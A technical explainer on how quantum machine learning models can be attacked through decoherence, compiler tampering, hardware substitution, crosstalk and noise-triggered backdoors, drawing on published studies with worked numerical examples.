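# Attacks on quantum machine learning through decoherence and circuit compilation

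## What is a quantum machine learning model, and where do noise and compilation enter it?

Quantum machine learning uses quantum computers to fit models to data and make predictions. The model is usually a short quantum circuit with adjustable angles, which an ordinary computer tunes until the circuit's output matches the training labels. Few people who train these models own a quantum computer, so they send their circuits to someone else's machine. Before a circuit runs, software rewrites it for that machine, a step called compilation. The machine is also noisy, so its answers are slightly wrong even without an attack. An attacker can worsen the noise, alter the circuit during compilation, or read the model out of the compiled circuit. A model on a private computer does not have these vulnerabilities.

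### A classifier made of one qubit

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the combination. The state can be pictured as a point on a sphere, with |0⟩ at the north pole and |1⟩ at the south. The rotation gates RX, RY and RZ turn the sphere about the x, y and z axes, each by a chosen angle. For example, RY(θ) takes |0⟩ to cos(θ/2)|0⟩ + sin(θ/2)|1⟩.

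That is already enough for a classifier. Take one number x as input, start the qubit in |0⟩, apply RY(x) and then RY(θ), where θ is the trainable angle. Rotations about the same axis add up, so the total turn is x + θ. Now count outcome 0 as +1 and outcome 1 as −1. The average over many runs is the expectation value of the operator Z, written ⟨Z⟩, and here

⟨Z⟩ = |α|² − |β|² = cos(x + θ).

The classifier outputs class A when ⟨Z⟩ is positive and class B when it is negative. Training adjusts θ, which moves the boundary between the classes.

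Each execution, or shot, yields only +1 or −1, so ⟨Z⟩ has to be estimated by averaging over many shots. The standard error of the average over S shots is √((1 − ⟨Z⟩²)/S), which is at most 1/√S. *Cross-Platform Benchmarking of GHZ-State Generation in Quantum Processors via Cloud Services* (Hernández, Aseguinolaza and colleagues, 2026) used 2,952 shots for each estimate, which gives a standard error of at most 0.018. With that many shots, an input whose true score is 0.01 would land on the wrong side of the boundary roughly three times in ten, even on a perfect machine. *Quantum Error Management in Practice* (2026) used 32,768 shots per circuit, which lowers the bound to below 0.006. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many shots.

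### From one qubit to a variational circuit

Larger models need gates that act on two qubits at once. The controlled-NOT gate, or CNOT, flips its second qubit when the first is 1. The controlled-Z gate, or CZ, reverses the sign of the |11⟩ part of the state. Both can entangle qubits, so their joint state can no longer be written as one state per qubit. Without two-qubit gates, a ten-qubit circuit would be ten separate one-qubit classifiers.

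A variational quantum circuit has the same structure as the one-qubit model. An encoding writes the input into the qubits, trainable layers of rotations and two-qubit gates transform it, and measurement returns ⟨Z⟩ for some or all of the qubits. Often a small classical network then uses these values to pick the class. A variational circuit used as a classifier or regressor is called a quantum neural network (QNN). *SoK* (Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common encodings. Angle encoding assigns one qubit to each input number and uses the number as a rotation angle, as above. Amplitude encoding makes the whole input vector the list of amplitudes, Σ xᵢ|i⟩, so N numbers fit into log₂N qubits and an image of 784 pixels fits into ten. Preparing these amplitudes requires a complicated circuit, with more gates for noise to act on.

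Training is a loop between the two computers. The classical optimiser updates the angles by θ ← θ − η∇L, where L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) and η is the step size. The parameter-shift rule is a common way to get the gradient on real hardware. For an ordinary rotation gate, the derivative of ⟨Z⟩ is half the difference between its values at θ + π/2 and at θ − π/2. For the one-qubit classifier, this gives the correct derivative, −sin(x + θ). The rule requires two circuits per angle per training example, so one pass over 1,000 examples with 40 angles takes 80,000 circuits.

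Each of those circuits goes through the compiler and the machine, so noise and tampering can affect the training as well as the finished model. Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Entangled Threats* that each circuit also encodes the input data as gates, so anyone who reconstructs the circuit can take both the model and the data.

### What noise does to the score

Decoherence is the loss of a qubit's quantum state to its surroundings, and it is described by two time constants. The relaxation time T1 sets how quickly a qubit decays from |1⟩ to |0⟩. A qubit that starts in |1⟩ is still there after time t with probability e^(−t/T1). The dephasing time T2 sets how quickly a superposition loses the phase relation between its |0⟩ and |1⟩ parts, which fades as e^(−t/T2). T2 cannot exceed twice T1.

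To write noise down, physicists replace the pair (α, β) with a density matrix ρ, which can also express plain uncertainty about which state a qubit is in. Amplitude damping, the noise that goes with T1, is

ρ → E₀ρE₀† + E₁ρE₁†, with E₀ = |0⟩⟨0| + √(1−γ)|1⟩⟨1| and E₁ = √γ|0⟩⟨1|,

where γ = 1 − e^(−t/T1) is the probability that a qubit in state 1 has fallen to 0. If it strikes just before measurement, the score changes from ⟨Z⟩ to (1−γ)⟨Z⟩ + γ. This is a push in one direction. At γ = 0.1, every input with a true score between −0.11 and 0 moves from class B to class A, and no input moves the other way.

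Depolarising noise replaces the state with the fully random one with probability p:

ρ → (1−p)ρ + pI/D,

where I is the identity matrix and D = 2ⁿ for n qubits. The score becomes (1−p)⟨Z⟩. It shrinks towards zero and keeps its sign, so the one-qubit classifier still answers correctly if the user can afford the shots, whose number grows as 1/(1−p)². At p = 0.9 that is a hundredfold. Papers differ in what they call p. Nowmi and colleagues write the single-qubit channel as a mixture of X, Y and Z errors, and their p is three quarters of the p used here.

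The table gives median values from Hernández and colleagues for one machine of each main type. A superconducting machine uses small electrical circuits as qubits and controls them with microwaves. A trapped-ion machine uses single charged atoms as qubits and controls them with lasers. The IBM values date from 14 July 2026.

| | ibm_pittsburgh (IBM, superconducting) | IBEX Q1 (AQT, trapped ion) |
|---|---|---|
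| Qubits | 156 | 12 |
| T1 | 285 µs | 1 s |
| T2 | 312 µs | 163 ms |
| Two-qubit gate error | 0.157% | 1.57% |
| Two-qubit gate time | 88 ns | 335 µs |
| Readout error | 0.42% | 0.22% |

The AQT machine's ions hold their state about 500 times longer than the IBM machine's qubits, but their gates are nearly 4,000 times slower. T2 is therefore long enough for about 3,500 two-qubit gates on the IBM machine and fewer than 500 on the AQT one. This comparison may not hold for other trapped-ion machines. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average two-qubit error of 0.079% for Quantinuum's 98-qubit ion machine, about half the IBM median. However, a layer of gates on all its qubits takes around 55 ms because the machine has to move and cool the ions.

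If every two-qubit gate fails independently with probability ε, a circuit with N of them runs without error with probability of about (1−ε)^N. For 100 gates, this probability is 85% on ibm_pittsburgh and 21% on IBEX Q1. *From Circuits to Hardware* (2026) estimates fidelity from gate counts in a similar way, but warns that the estimate ignores factors including readout errors, calibration drift and crosstalk, in which operations on some qubits unintentionally affect others. These omissions matter, as Hernández and colleagues found when they prepared entangled states of growing size. On the superconducting machines, the error per qubit was about ten times the median two-qubit gate error.

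Error rates also vary widely around their medians. Across the pairs of qubits used in *Quantum-centric assessment of saturated ferromagnetism beyond the flat-band limit* (2026), the CZ error on ibm_pittsburgh ranged from 0.08% to 20.7%. Performance can also change without an attack. When Hernández and colleagues went from 21 to 22 qubits on that machine, the fidelity fell from 0.51 to 0.30, far more than shot noise could explain. They attributed the drop to a different choice of qubits or to calibration drift. An owner whose model suddenly gets worse can therefore plausibly blame ordinary hardware variation, and a saboteur could use the same explanation as cover.

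### From circuit to pulses

Transpilation turns the circuit as written into one that a given machine can run. An example is a three-qubit model with an RY rotation on each qubit to encode the input, a ring of CNOT gates (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1), and a trainable RY on each qubit at the end. Real compilers interleave the steps below, but the logic is the same.

The compiler first translates the circuit into the machine's native gates. IBM's Heron machines offer CZ, RZ, X, √X (a quarter turn about the X axis) and an identity gate. A CNOT becomes a CZ with single-qubit gates around it. RY(θ) becomes √X, RZ(θ+π), √X, RZ(π), in that order. So every input value and trained parameter in the model ends up in the angle of an RZ gate.

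Next, the compiler chooses a layout, assigning qubits 1, 2 and 3 to physical qubits. CZ errors vary by a factor of 250, so this choice alone can determine whether a model works. Suppose the compiler picks three good qubits in a row. Qubits 3 and 1 are then not neighbours, so routing has to add a SWAP gate, which exchanges the states of two adjacent qubits, before the gate from 3 to 1 can run. A SWAP takes three CNOTs, so the ring grows from three two-qubit gates to six. If the SWAP exchanges qubits 2 and 3, optimisation can cancel its first CNOT with the CNOT just before it, leaving four gates. IBEX Q1 would need only the original three, because any two of its ions can interact.

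After the SWAP, measuring the middle physical qubit gives the result for qubit 3. The compiler must track this change and relabel the results, so a wrong label can corrupt a model just as a wrong gate can.

Scheduling assigns a start time to each gate, and some qubits have to wait. Waiting itself does harm. On ibm_pittsburgh, γ is about 3.4% after 10 µs of idling and about 30% after 100 µs. Someone who compares only the gates before and after compilation will miss the waits, because they don't change any gates. Even small circuits can have long schedules. *Geometric heat pumping on a quantum processor* (2026) reports a three-qubit circuit that compiled to 384 CZ gates and lasted about 0.69 ms. That is longer than the median T1 of every superconducting machine in the benchmark by Hernández and colleagues, though the circuit measures and resets qubits along the way.

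Finally, the control electronics turn each gate into pulses of microwaves or laser light, except RZ, which is usually called a virtual Z rotation. Turning a qubit about the Z axis and then sending a pulse has the same effect as leaving the qubit alone and shifting the phase of that pulse and all later ones, so the software only tracks the phase. Ransford and colleagues describe this for Helios, and superconducting machines commonly do the same with microwaves. A virtual Z takes no time and adds practically no error. With virtual Z rotations, the model's inputs and trained angles reach the hardware only as phase shifts between otherwise identical √X pulses.

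Who carries out these steps depends on the service. IBM's standard interface accepts only circuits already in the machine's own gates, as *Quantum Error Management in Practice* notes, so users can transpile on their own computers with Qiskit, IBM's open-source package. On Amazon Braket, a cloud service that resells time on several makers' machines, the hardware provider does the final compilation by default under rules that the user cannot set, according to Hernández and colleagues. For AQT, IQM and Rigetti machines, Braket also offers a mode that runs native gates unchanged on qubits the user chooses. Helios instead assigns physical qubits while the program is running. Who compiles the circuit affects how much a user can verify. Debus and colleagues observe that tools for checking whether two circuits are equivalent help only if the user controls the transpilation.

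### Four attackers

*SoK Paper* (Kundu and Ghosh, 2024) lists the assets at risk in a rented model: its architecture, training data, encoding and trained parameters. Four parties can access some of these.

| Attacker | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a model | The model and its training data, but not the customer's later inputs | Training data, angles and gates, before delivery |
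| Author or operator of the compiler | The circuit, including angles and encoded input | Gates, choice of qubits, waiting times, labels of results |
| Hardware provider | The compiled circuit, pulses and results | Choice of machine, calibration, pulses, reported results |
| Another user of the machine | Its own results, and whatever leaks from neighbouring qubits or from timing | Its own circuit and, within limits, when and where it runs |

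A compiler's operator sees every circuit that customers send. The author of a compiler package that runs on the customer's own computer can make the package misbehave, but sees the circuits only if the package also sends data back. When the provider compiles the circuits, as on Braket by default, two rows of the table describe the same company.

A provider's attack can be simple. *Security Aspects of Quantum Machine Learning* (2022) raises the possibility that a cloud vendor quietly assigns a job to poor hardware. Machines from the same maker differ enough for this to matter. *A Physics-Informed Neuro-Fuzzy Framework for Quantum Error Attribution* (2026) gives a median T1 of 145 µs and a CZ error of 0.27% for IBM's ibm_fez. With those figures, the 100-gate estimate falls from 85% to 76%. Another user has the least power of the four, and most of that power depends on multi-tenancy, which means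 running different users' circuits on one processor at the same time.

A supplier or a compiler can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output under a condition the attacker controls, typically a mark in the input called a trigger. Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works, and both are needed to judge it. Clean data accuracy (CDA) is the share of inputs without a trigger that the backdoored model classifies correctly. It should match the accuracy of a model without a backdoor, or the owner will notice. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. *HarmQ* (2026), a backdoor attack on QNNs, reports an ASR above 98% in all configurations, with a loss of clean accuracy that is typically under 1%. Its comparison on handwritten digits also includes an older attack,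 QUAP, with a clean accuracy of 92.2% and an ASR of only 3.4%, so that backdoor is well hidden but rarely works. ASR should also be compared with the score of a model without a backdoor, which would be about 50% in a two-class task where half of the triggered inputs already belong to the attacker's class.

### Which threats are specific to quantum models?

One rough test is whether the attack would still work if the owner ran the model on an exact simulator on their own computer. Corrupting the training data would still work, and so would evasion, which makes a small change to an input so that a classifier errs. The attack in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) would also work, because the attacker plants the backdoor through training and leaves the requested circuit design unchanged. Attacks that rely on crosstalk from a neighbour's circuit, a tampering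 compiler or leaks from the control electronics would not work. *QDoor* (2023) is an intermediate case, because its backdoor takes effect when a compiler simplifies the circuit by approximation, which an owner could in principle do on their own computer.

Two published taxonomies similarly separate attacks specific to quantum models from those that resemble classical attacks. *Predominant Aspects on Security for Quantum Machine Learning* (Franco, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2024) excludes attacks with a direct classical counterpart and covers injected faults, deliberate noise, and quantum classifiers' increasing sensitivity to small disturbances as they get larger. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the part of the system they target, and finds that attacks on inputs and measurements resemble classical ones, while attacks on the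 circuit and the hardware are new. Nowmi and colleagues instead sort attacks by the attacker's access: black-box attackers can only send queries or supply data, grey-box attackers see some intermediate material such as transpiled circuits, and white-box attackers see everything.

Debus and colleagues order attacks by time, with a model in five stages adapted from the "kill chains" of ordinary computer security:

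1. Reconnaissance: learning about the circuit, for instance from power use or timing (a side channel).
2. Initial access: getting a foothold, such as poisoned training data or a job that runs next to the victim's.
3. Model access and manipulation: changing gates, adding noise or probing the model with crafted inputs.
4. Persistence: leaving something behind that lasts, typically a backdoor.
5. Exfiltration or impact: stealing the model or its data, or making it fail.

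This scheme is useful because it shows how one attack can depend on another. An attacker who has learned the circuit's structure from a side channel can design gates to insert during transpilation, so a defence against the leak also hinders the tampering. Some techniques belong to more than one stage, and the order of the stages came from a survey of separate attacks, few of which had been combined. Debus and colleagues complain that many papers in the field don't specify the attacker's assumed access. They also note that published noise attacks had mostly worsened models' overall performance without producing a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. A year later, *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) tested a chain of attacks on trapped-ion hardware.

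## How can an attacker use decoherence against a model?

An attacker can corrupt a model's answers without changing what its circuit computes, by making the circuit run longer or use more gates so that it is exposed to more noise. The altered circuit will still pass software checks for equivalence with the original. Noise that affects every qubit equally usually doesn't change which class scores highest, which helps explain why the noise attacks that Debus and colleagues surveyed had mostly not produced a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. An attacker who can choose which qubits the noise affects has much more control.

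### When added noise changes the prediction

Suppose a model has two classes, measures ⟨Z⟩ on one qubit for each, and picks the class with the higher score. For some input, the scores are 0.20 and 0.10. Depolarising noise with p = 0.2 on the whole state shrinks them to 0.16 and 0.08. The model should still pick the first class, but the gap between the scores is 0.8 times as large, so measuring it equally reliably takes 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many shots. Without the extra shots, the model makes more errors. In the one-qubit classifier with 2,952 shots, an input with a true score of 0.05 is misclassified about once in 300 attempts. If noise shrinks that score to 0.04, the rate rises to about once in 67.

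Models with a classical layer after the measurement are less safe. If that layer assigns class A whenever the score exceeds 0.3, shrinking an input's score from 0.35 to 0.28 moves the input out of class A.

Amplitude damping is more useful to an attacker. Let the machine measure the first qubit at once and the second after a wait of 0.2 T1. The probability of decay during the wait is γ = 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18, so the second score becomes 0.82 × 0.10 + 0.18 ≈ 0.26, and the second class wins. At the median T1 of ibm_pittsburgh, the wait is 57 µs. If s₁ and s₂ are the true scores, the second class overtakes the first once

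γ > (s₁ − s₂)/(1 − s₂).

Here the threshold is 0.11, which is reached after about 34 µs. If both qubits wait for 57 µs, the scores rise to about 0.35 and 0.26 and keep their order. Any equal damping preserves the order, because (1−γ)s + γ increases with s.

Decay only pushes a score up, towards +1. An attacker can reverse the push by placing one X gate before the wait and another after it. The two gates cancel, so the circuit's function stays the same, but the qubit's 0 and 1 are swapped during the wait and its score becomes (1−γ)s − γ. In the one-qubit classifier, a score of 0.10 ends at −0.10 after the same wait, and the input changes class. The extra gates might not look odd, because legitimate compilers also put pairs of X pulses into idle periods to suppress slow phase errors, a technique called dynamical decoupling.

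So the attacker can choose the direction of the error, but not which inputs are misclassified. The attack shifts the model's output in the same way for every input, and only inputs classified by a narrow margin change class. An owner who tracks the balance of predictions would see the model predict one class more often and the other less often.

Dephasing just before measurement does nothing, because ⟨Z⟩ doesn't depend on the phase. It has to strike between gates. If the qubit of the one-qubit classifier waits for time t between RY(x) and RY(θ), and only dephasing acts, the score is

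⟨Z⟩ = cos x cos θ − e^(−t/T2) sin x sin θ.

With x = θ = 50°, the score starts at −0.17 and crosses zero after 0.35 T2, about 110 µs on ibm_pittsburgh. Relaxation also raises the score in this example, and with both effects the class changes after about 73 µs.

Experiments with ordinary noise are consistent with this. *Anomaly Detection with Quantum SVR in the NISQ Era* (Tscharke, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2025) studied a regression method that compares data points through their quantum states. The method tolerated depolarising, phase and bit-flip noise fairly well, but amplitude damping and miscalibrated gates did more harm.

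How the model encodes its input also matters. *Critical Evaluation of Quantum Machine Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that QNNs with amplitude encoding reached 93% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without noise, but fell below 5% under deliberately misleading inputs and depolarising noise with p = 0.01. The noise probably didn't cause this drop alone, because depolarising noise pushes a classifier towards guessing, which scores about 10% on ten digits. Accuracy generally falls below that only when someone has chosen the inputs to mislead the classifier. Angle encoding was more stable in shallow, noisy circuits.

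### Ways to add noise without changing the function

The simplest manipulation is to run the circuit on bad qubits, which can matter much more than adding gates. The worst pair in the published ibm_pittsburgh data had a CZ error of 20.7%. If that error is depolarising, it corresponds to p ≈ 0.28 per gate, and one SWAP across the pair (three two-qubit gates) shrinks a score to 0.38 of its value. The first score in the example would fall from 0.20 to below 0.08, which is below the second score, provided the second class's qubit isn't in the bad pair. With gates of median quality, an attacker would need about 110 SWAPs to halve the score.

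The attacker can also insert needless SWAPs. Two SWAPs in a row on the same qubits cancel, so the pair adds six noisy gates without changing the circuit's function. An uncompromised optimisation step would delete them, so the attacker has to add them after optimisation or put a barrier between them that stops the optimiser from cancelling them. A single SWAP also works if the compiler then relabels the results correctly.

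A user who counts gates may not recognise the padding, because ordinary compiler settings already give very different counts. *QNBAD* (Chu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compiled one four-qubit circuit in several ways. A good layout with a routing method that plans ahead gave 7 CNOTs. Either a poor initial layout on the same physical qubits or a simpler routing method gave 10, and a different set of qubits gave 16. At 1% error per gate, 7 gates run without error 93% of the time and 16 gates 85% of the time.

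Delays do not change the gate count. The compiler can write them into the circuit, where they appear in the schedule, or the provider can add them later in the control electronics, where the user cannot see them. They also add little running time. A 57 µs wait repeated over 2,952 shots adds 0.17 seconds, which is easy to miss on a shared machine with a queue.

An attacker could falsify calibration data to make an uncompromised compiler choose bad qubits. Providers publish error rates and coherence times for each qubit, and compilers use them to choose a layout. *Noise-Adaptive Compiler Mappings for Noisy Intermediate-Scale Quantum Computers* (2019) found that, on a 16-qubit IBM machine, a compiler using the daily data raised programs' success rates by up to nine times compared with one that found optimal layouts without the data. Falsified data could remove that gain and even make success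 rates lower than they would be without data, because a compiler without data picks good and bad qubits by chance, while inverted data would make it favor the bad ones. The experiment used genuine data, and falsifying calibration data appears to be only a proposal so far.

Public calibration data also helps an attacker who has no access to the cloud service. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) describes an attacker who alters the output of transpilation, using the machine's known noise profile to do the most damage while staying hard to detect. These changes also alter the circuit's function, so an equivalence check could catch them. If the attacker used the same data only to move the circuit to worse qubits, the circuit would pass the check.

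| Manipulation | Who can do it | What the user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Poor qubits | Author or operator of the compiler; a provider that compiles | A layout on qubits with bad published figures, if the service returns the layout |
| Needless SWAPs | Same | More two-qubit gates and a deeper circuit, possibly within the normal range |
| Inserted delays | Same; the provider can also add them after submission | A longer schedule with the same gates, or nothing if the provider adds them |
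| False calibration data | The provider; anyone who can alter the data before the compiler reads it | Good published figures but poor results; the user's own tests of the qubits disagree with the figures |
| Substituted machine | The provider, or a service that resells machine time | Lower accuracy, or nothing if the replacement passes the user's tests |

Another user of the machine can't do any of these things directly, although circuits on neighbouring qubits can add noise through crosstalk.

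### A provider that substitutes the machine

*Security Aspects of Quantum Machine Learning* suggests that a provider might use a worse machine to save money or to cover up for hardware that doesn't meet its advertised specification. The replacement has to accept the compiled circuit, so the easiest choice is a machine with the same native gates and qubit connections. A worse machine also makes the other attacks easier. With ibm_fez's median T1 of 145 µs, the second class in the example overtakes the first after about 17 µs instead of 34.

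A replacement machine can also do harm without being worse than the original. Some owners train a model under a particular machine's noise so that the parameters suit that machine. Chu and colleagues did this for a circuit that estimates the energy of a helium molecule, He₂, with IBM's Cairo machine as the target. The model kept a low error on Cairo, but on Brooklyn, another IBM machine, its error was larger than that of a model trained without noise. A provider who swaps machines after training could therefore do the most harm to the customers who adapted their models most carefully.

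Upadhyay and Ghosh addressed untrusted vendors in *Robust and Secure Hybrid Quantum-Classical Computation on Untrusted Cloud-Based Quantum Hardware* (2022). According to the review *Quantum Cloud Computing* (2024), they modelled tampering and its effects and proposed a heuristic for detecting compromised hardware. *QCIVET* (2026) says they spread shots across several machines, then either take a majority vote or shift shots adaptively. A simple majority vote works only if most of the machines haven't been tampered with. *Evaluating Security Properties in the Execution of Quantum Circuits* (Bernardi, Bisicchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that an enhanced method of cutting circuits into pieces can tolerate five malicious processors out of six.

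A careful provider would choose a substitute that passes the customer's tests. *QML-PipeGuard* (Yeniaras, 2026) calls this a channel-substitution attack. A channel is everything a machine does to a quantum state, including noise. Describing an arbitrary channel on one qubit takes 12 numbers, and a customer who checks one expectation value for one input learns only one fact about them. For example, extra dephasing just before measurement changes the channel but not ⟨Z⟩.

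Yeniaras considers three uses of the attack: evading an audit, downgrading a paid service and forging results in a reproducibility review. In a staged attack on an IBM Heron r2 processor, the substituted channel in a model for detecting network intrusions passed the weaker test, which checks a single quantity. The paper's proposed verifier rejected it and accepted the honest channel. The experiment shows that ordinary accuracy tests can miss a substitution, but it isn't evidence that any provider has made one.

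### The German government's noise experiments

On 13 March 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a study of threats to quantum machine learning that it had commissioned from the consultancy adesso, the software company Quantagonia and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. *Security Aspects of Quantum Machine Learning (SecQML)* (Franco, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2025) says the work includes new experiments on noise-based attacks against QNN classifiers. BSI's project page, *Quantum Machine Learning*, lists these experiments separately from the study's tests of encodings, transpilation and readout. The encoding tests used quantum support vector machines rather than QNNs, so their results don't carry over to the noise attacks.

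The noise was mainly crosstalk, which an attacker causes by running a circuit beside the victim's. Fraunhofer IKS's *How secure are quantum machine learning systems?* reports that this attack was "highly effective on the old generation chips" and that modern devices are no longer vulnerable. The summary gives no accuracies, so it's unclear how much accuracy the classifiers lost on the older chips, or how small the loss had to be for the newer ones to count as not vulnerable.

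The second half of that finding now looks too optimistic. *Crosstalk-Induced Row Hammer Attacks on Quantum Random Access Codes* (2026) measured crosstalk on current IBM and IQM processors and found deviations on every device under at least some configurations. However, it measured the outcomes of single victim qubits, which can shift without changing a classifier's answers. Both results could be right if the remaining crosstalk is too weak to matter for the models in SecQML.

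### A backdoor that a machine's noise triggers

All the attacks described so far need access to the compiler or the machine. A model supplier can instead train the parameters so that ordinary noise on one particular machine degrades the model's results. QNBAD, an attack by Chu and colleagues, does this by targeting zero-noise extrapolation (ZNE), a common way of correcting for noise.

Zero-noise extrapolation (ZNE) runs the same circuit several times with the noise deliberately increased, then uses the trend to estimate the result without noise. For example, suppose the true value of an energy is −5, and a circuit gives −4 at normal noise and −3 at doubled noise. A straight line through these two points gives the true value at zero noise. Now suppose an attacker has trained the parameters so that the reading at doubled noise is −3.6, while the reading at normal noise is still −4. The extrapolated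 answer is then −4.4. In general, the two-point estimate is 2f(1) − f(2), where f(T) is the reading at T times the normal noise. An error in f(1) is therefore doubled in the estimate, and an error in f(2) shifts the estimate by the same amount, even though no user would treat that reading as a result.

The attacker in QNBAD supplies pre-trained parameters. Training a variational circuit from scratch is expensive and often stalls, so users download parameters that somebody else has already tuned for a similar problem. The attacker publishes a poisoned set and needs no special access to the compiler, the machine or the user's data. Training has two goals. The circuit must give accurate results when there is little noise, and its readings must go wrong under the target machine's noise. Chu and colleagues tried three versions of the second goal:

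- FreeDrift pushes the reading at normal noise as far as possible from the clean circuit's.
- MimicSlope shifts the readings at all noise levels by the same amount, so the curve keeps its shape.
- SilentShift keeps the reading at normal noise correct and lowers the readings at high noise, as in the example above.

SilentShift minimises |f_back(1) − f_clean(1)| + f_back(n), where f_back and f_clean are the readings of the poisoned and clean circuits at a given noise level and n is the highest level. The tasks measure energies and similar quantities with negative values, which noise pulls upwards, so lowering the readings at the highest noise levels flattens the curve of readings against noise. Training adds the attack term only when the main task is close to its target, and increases the term's weight as the main task improves. Without this schedule, the loss fell slowly and kept oscillating.

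Chu and colleagues tested six circuits of 6 to 17 qubits for estimating the energies of two molecules or finding the best way to split a graph. They report running the circuits on four older IBM machines, using zero-noise extrapolation (ZNE) with noise factors from 1 to 6 and a quadratic fit. The table gives the geometric mean of the six tasks' errors after ZNE.

| Machine | Clean circuit | FreeDrift | MimicSlope | SilentShift |
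|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 0.448 | 1.445 | 0.924 | 0.754 |
| Montreal | 0.125 | 0.615 | 0.268 | 0.216 |
| Guadalupe | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Brooklyn | 0.007 | 0.081 | 0.043 | 0.033 |

The attack raised the error in 71 of the 72 combinations of task, machine and version. The exception was SilentShift on one molecule on Montreal, where the poisoned circuit had a slightly lower error than the clean one. The headline figure is an 11.7-fold increase, for FreeDrift on Brooklyn. The 3.2-fold increase on Cairo is more serious, because users care about the size of the error, and the attack added about 1.0 on Cairo but only about 0.07 on Brooklyn.

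On Cairo, FreeDrift added almost the same error with either fit, 0.87 with a straight line and 0.95 with an exponential. Chu and colleagues conclude that the attack works better with more accurate fits, because it doubled the error with the straight line and raised it 5.2 times with the exponential. But the ratio grew mainly because the clean circuit's error was smaller with the exponential. Still, a user can't escape the attack by picking a better fit. *Backdoor Threats in Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026), a survey, draws the broader lesson that error mitigation can become a route for attack.

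The backdoor's trigger is the noise of one compiled circuit on one machine, so the attacker has to predict both. Chu and colleagues fixed the compilation by assigning the model's qubits to the first physical qubits in order and using one particular routing method. They then changed one setting at a time for the He₂ circuit with MimicSlope. A different initial layout brought the error to within 0.01 of the clean circuit's. A different routing method, set of qubits or machine also stopped the backdoor from activating, and changing the routing or the qubits made the error slightly smaller than the clean circuit's.

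This makes the backdoor hard to find, since a user who tests the parameters on a simulator or on another machine gets good results. It also means the backdoor would rarely be triggered, because a compiler that picks the best qubits from each day's calibration data would seldom use the layout the attacker planned for. The attacker has no control over the victim's compiler in this threat model. The attacker might get around that by publishing "recommended" compiler settings along with the parameters, though the experiments don't test whether users would follow them.

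Recalibration is another obstacle. Gate errors and coherence times change within days, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor may stop working unless the attacker retrains it on fresh data and publishes it again. They suggest training on several noise models at once to make the attack work on more machines, but they haven't tested this. The backdoor's sensitivity to noise also helps users, because running the circuit again with a different layout can expose it.

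None of the six tasks involved a classifier, so QNBAD has no attack success rate in the usual sense. It increases the error without steering it to a chosen class. A QNN that uses ZNE to correct its scores would be subject to the same kind of distortion. MimicSlope's fixed shift would move one of the model's scores relative to another, much like the unequal damping in the two-class example. It is an open question whether an attacker could train that shift to hold across thousands of inputs, because each input changes the encoding gates and so the effect of the noise.

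## Can another user of the same quantum computer disturb a model?

Another user can disturb a model if both circuits run on the same chip at the same time, or if one circuit inherits qubits that the other left in the wrong state. Researchers have ruined the output of small circuits on real IBM machines by running an attacker's gates beside them. However, they supplied both the attacker and the victim, because cloud providers generally don't run strangers' circuits side by side. There is also little evidence about learning models. Most of the victims were search or arithmetic circuits, and the most dramatic result for a classifier comes from a three-qubit simulation.

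### How one user's gates reach another's qubits

Two-qubit gates on a superconducting chip require neighbouring qubits to interact, and some of that interaction usually remains when no gate is running. Gicev, Harper and colleagues (2026), in *Crosstalk In Contemporary Quantum Devices*, describe this residual coupling as a dominant source of crosstalk on such machines. The coupling shifts the energy of the state in which both neighbours are 1. If the shift corresponds to a frequency f, the victim's qubit turns about the z axis by an angle φ = 2πft over a time t, but only when its neighbour is in state 1.

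Suppose this happens to the one-qubit classifier between RY(x) and RY(θ). The score becomes

⟨Z⟩ = cos x cos θ − cos φ sin x sin θ.

This is the formula for dephasing with cos φ in place of e^(−t/T2), but cos φ can become negative. In the earlier example with x = θ = 50°, and with f set to 50 kHz for illustration, the score rises from −0.17, crosses zero after 2.5 µs and reaches +1 after 10 µs, so the model then gives the wrong class in every shot. With dephasing alone, the score took about 110 µs to cross zero on ibm_pittsburgh and could never exceed 0.41. An attacker could control the rotation just by leaving the neighbouring qubit in 0 or 1. Dynamical decoupling weakens the effect, as do tunable couplers, which reduce the interaction between qubits when no gate is running.

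Frequency collisions are another cause of crosstalk. A microwave pulse acts on any qubit whose frequency matches it, so manufacturers give neighbouring qubits different frequencies. The usable range is limited, and collisions become harder to avoid as chips grow. IBM's sparse "heavy-hexagonal" layout helps because it needs only three frequencies to make every qubit differ from its neighbours.

Two-qubit gates are another source of disturbance. On IBM's older machines, the electronics perform a CNOT by driving one qubit at the other's frequency, and this pulse can also disturb a third qubit with a similar frequency. Gicev and colleagues cite measurements in which the disturbance did not generally weaken with distance.

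Trapped ions of one species are identical atoms, so a laser tuned to one ion is tuned to all of them. Unless the beam is narrow enough to miss the neighbouring ion, its edge applies a weak version of the gate there. If the neighbour turns 2% as far as the target, a half turn of the target turns the neighbour by 3.6°, and 25 such pulses can add up to a quarter turn. Ions further along the chain receive far less light. Two-qubit gates also use vibrations that the ions share, so simultaneous gates on adjacent pairs interfere with each other.

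Measurement also causes crosstalk. Ions scatter light during measurement, and other ions can absorb it. *Security Implications of Measurement Based Crosstalk on Superconducting Quantum Computers* (2026) showed on the VTT Q50 machine that measurement crosstalk on superconducting chips can be used for spying.

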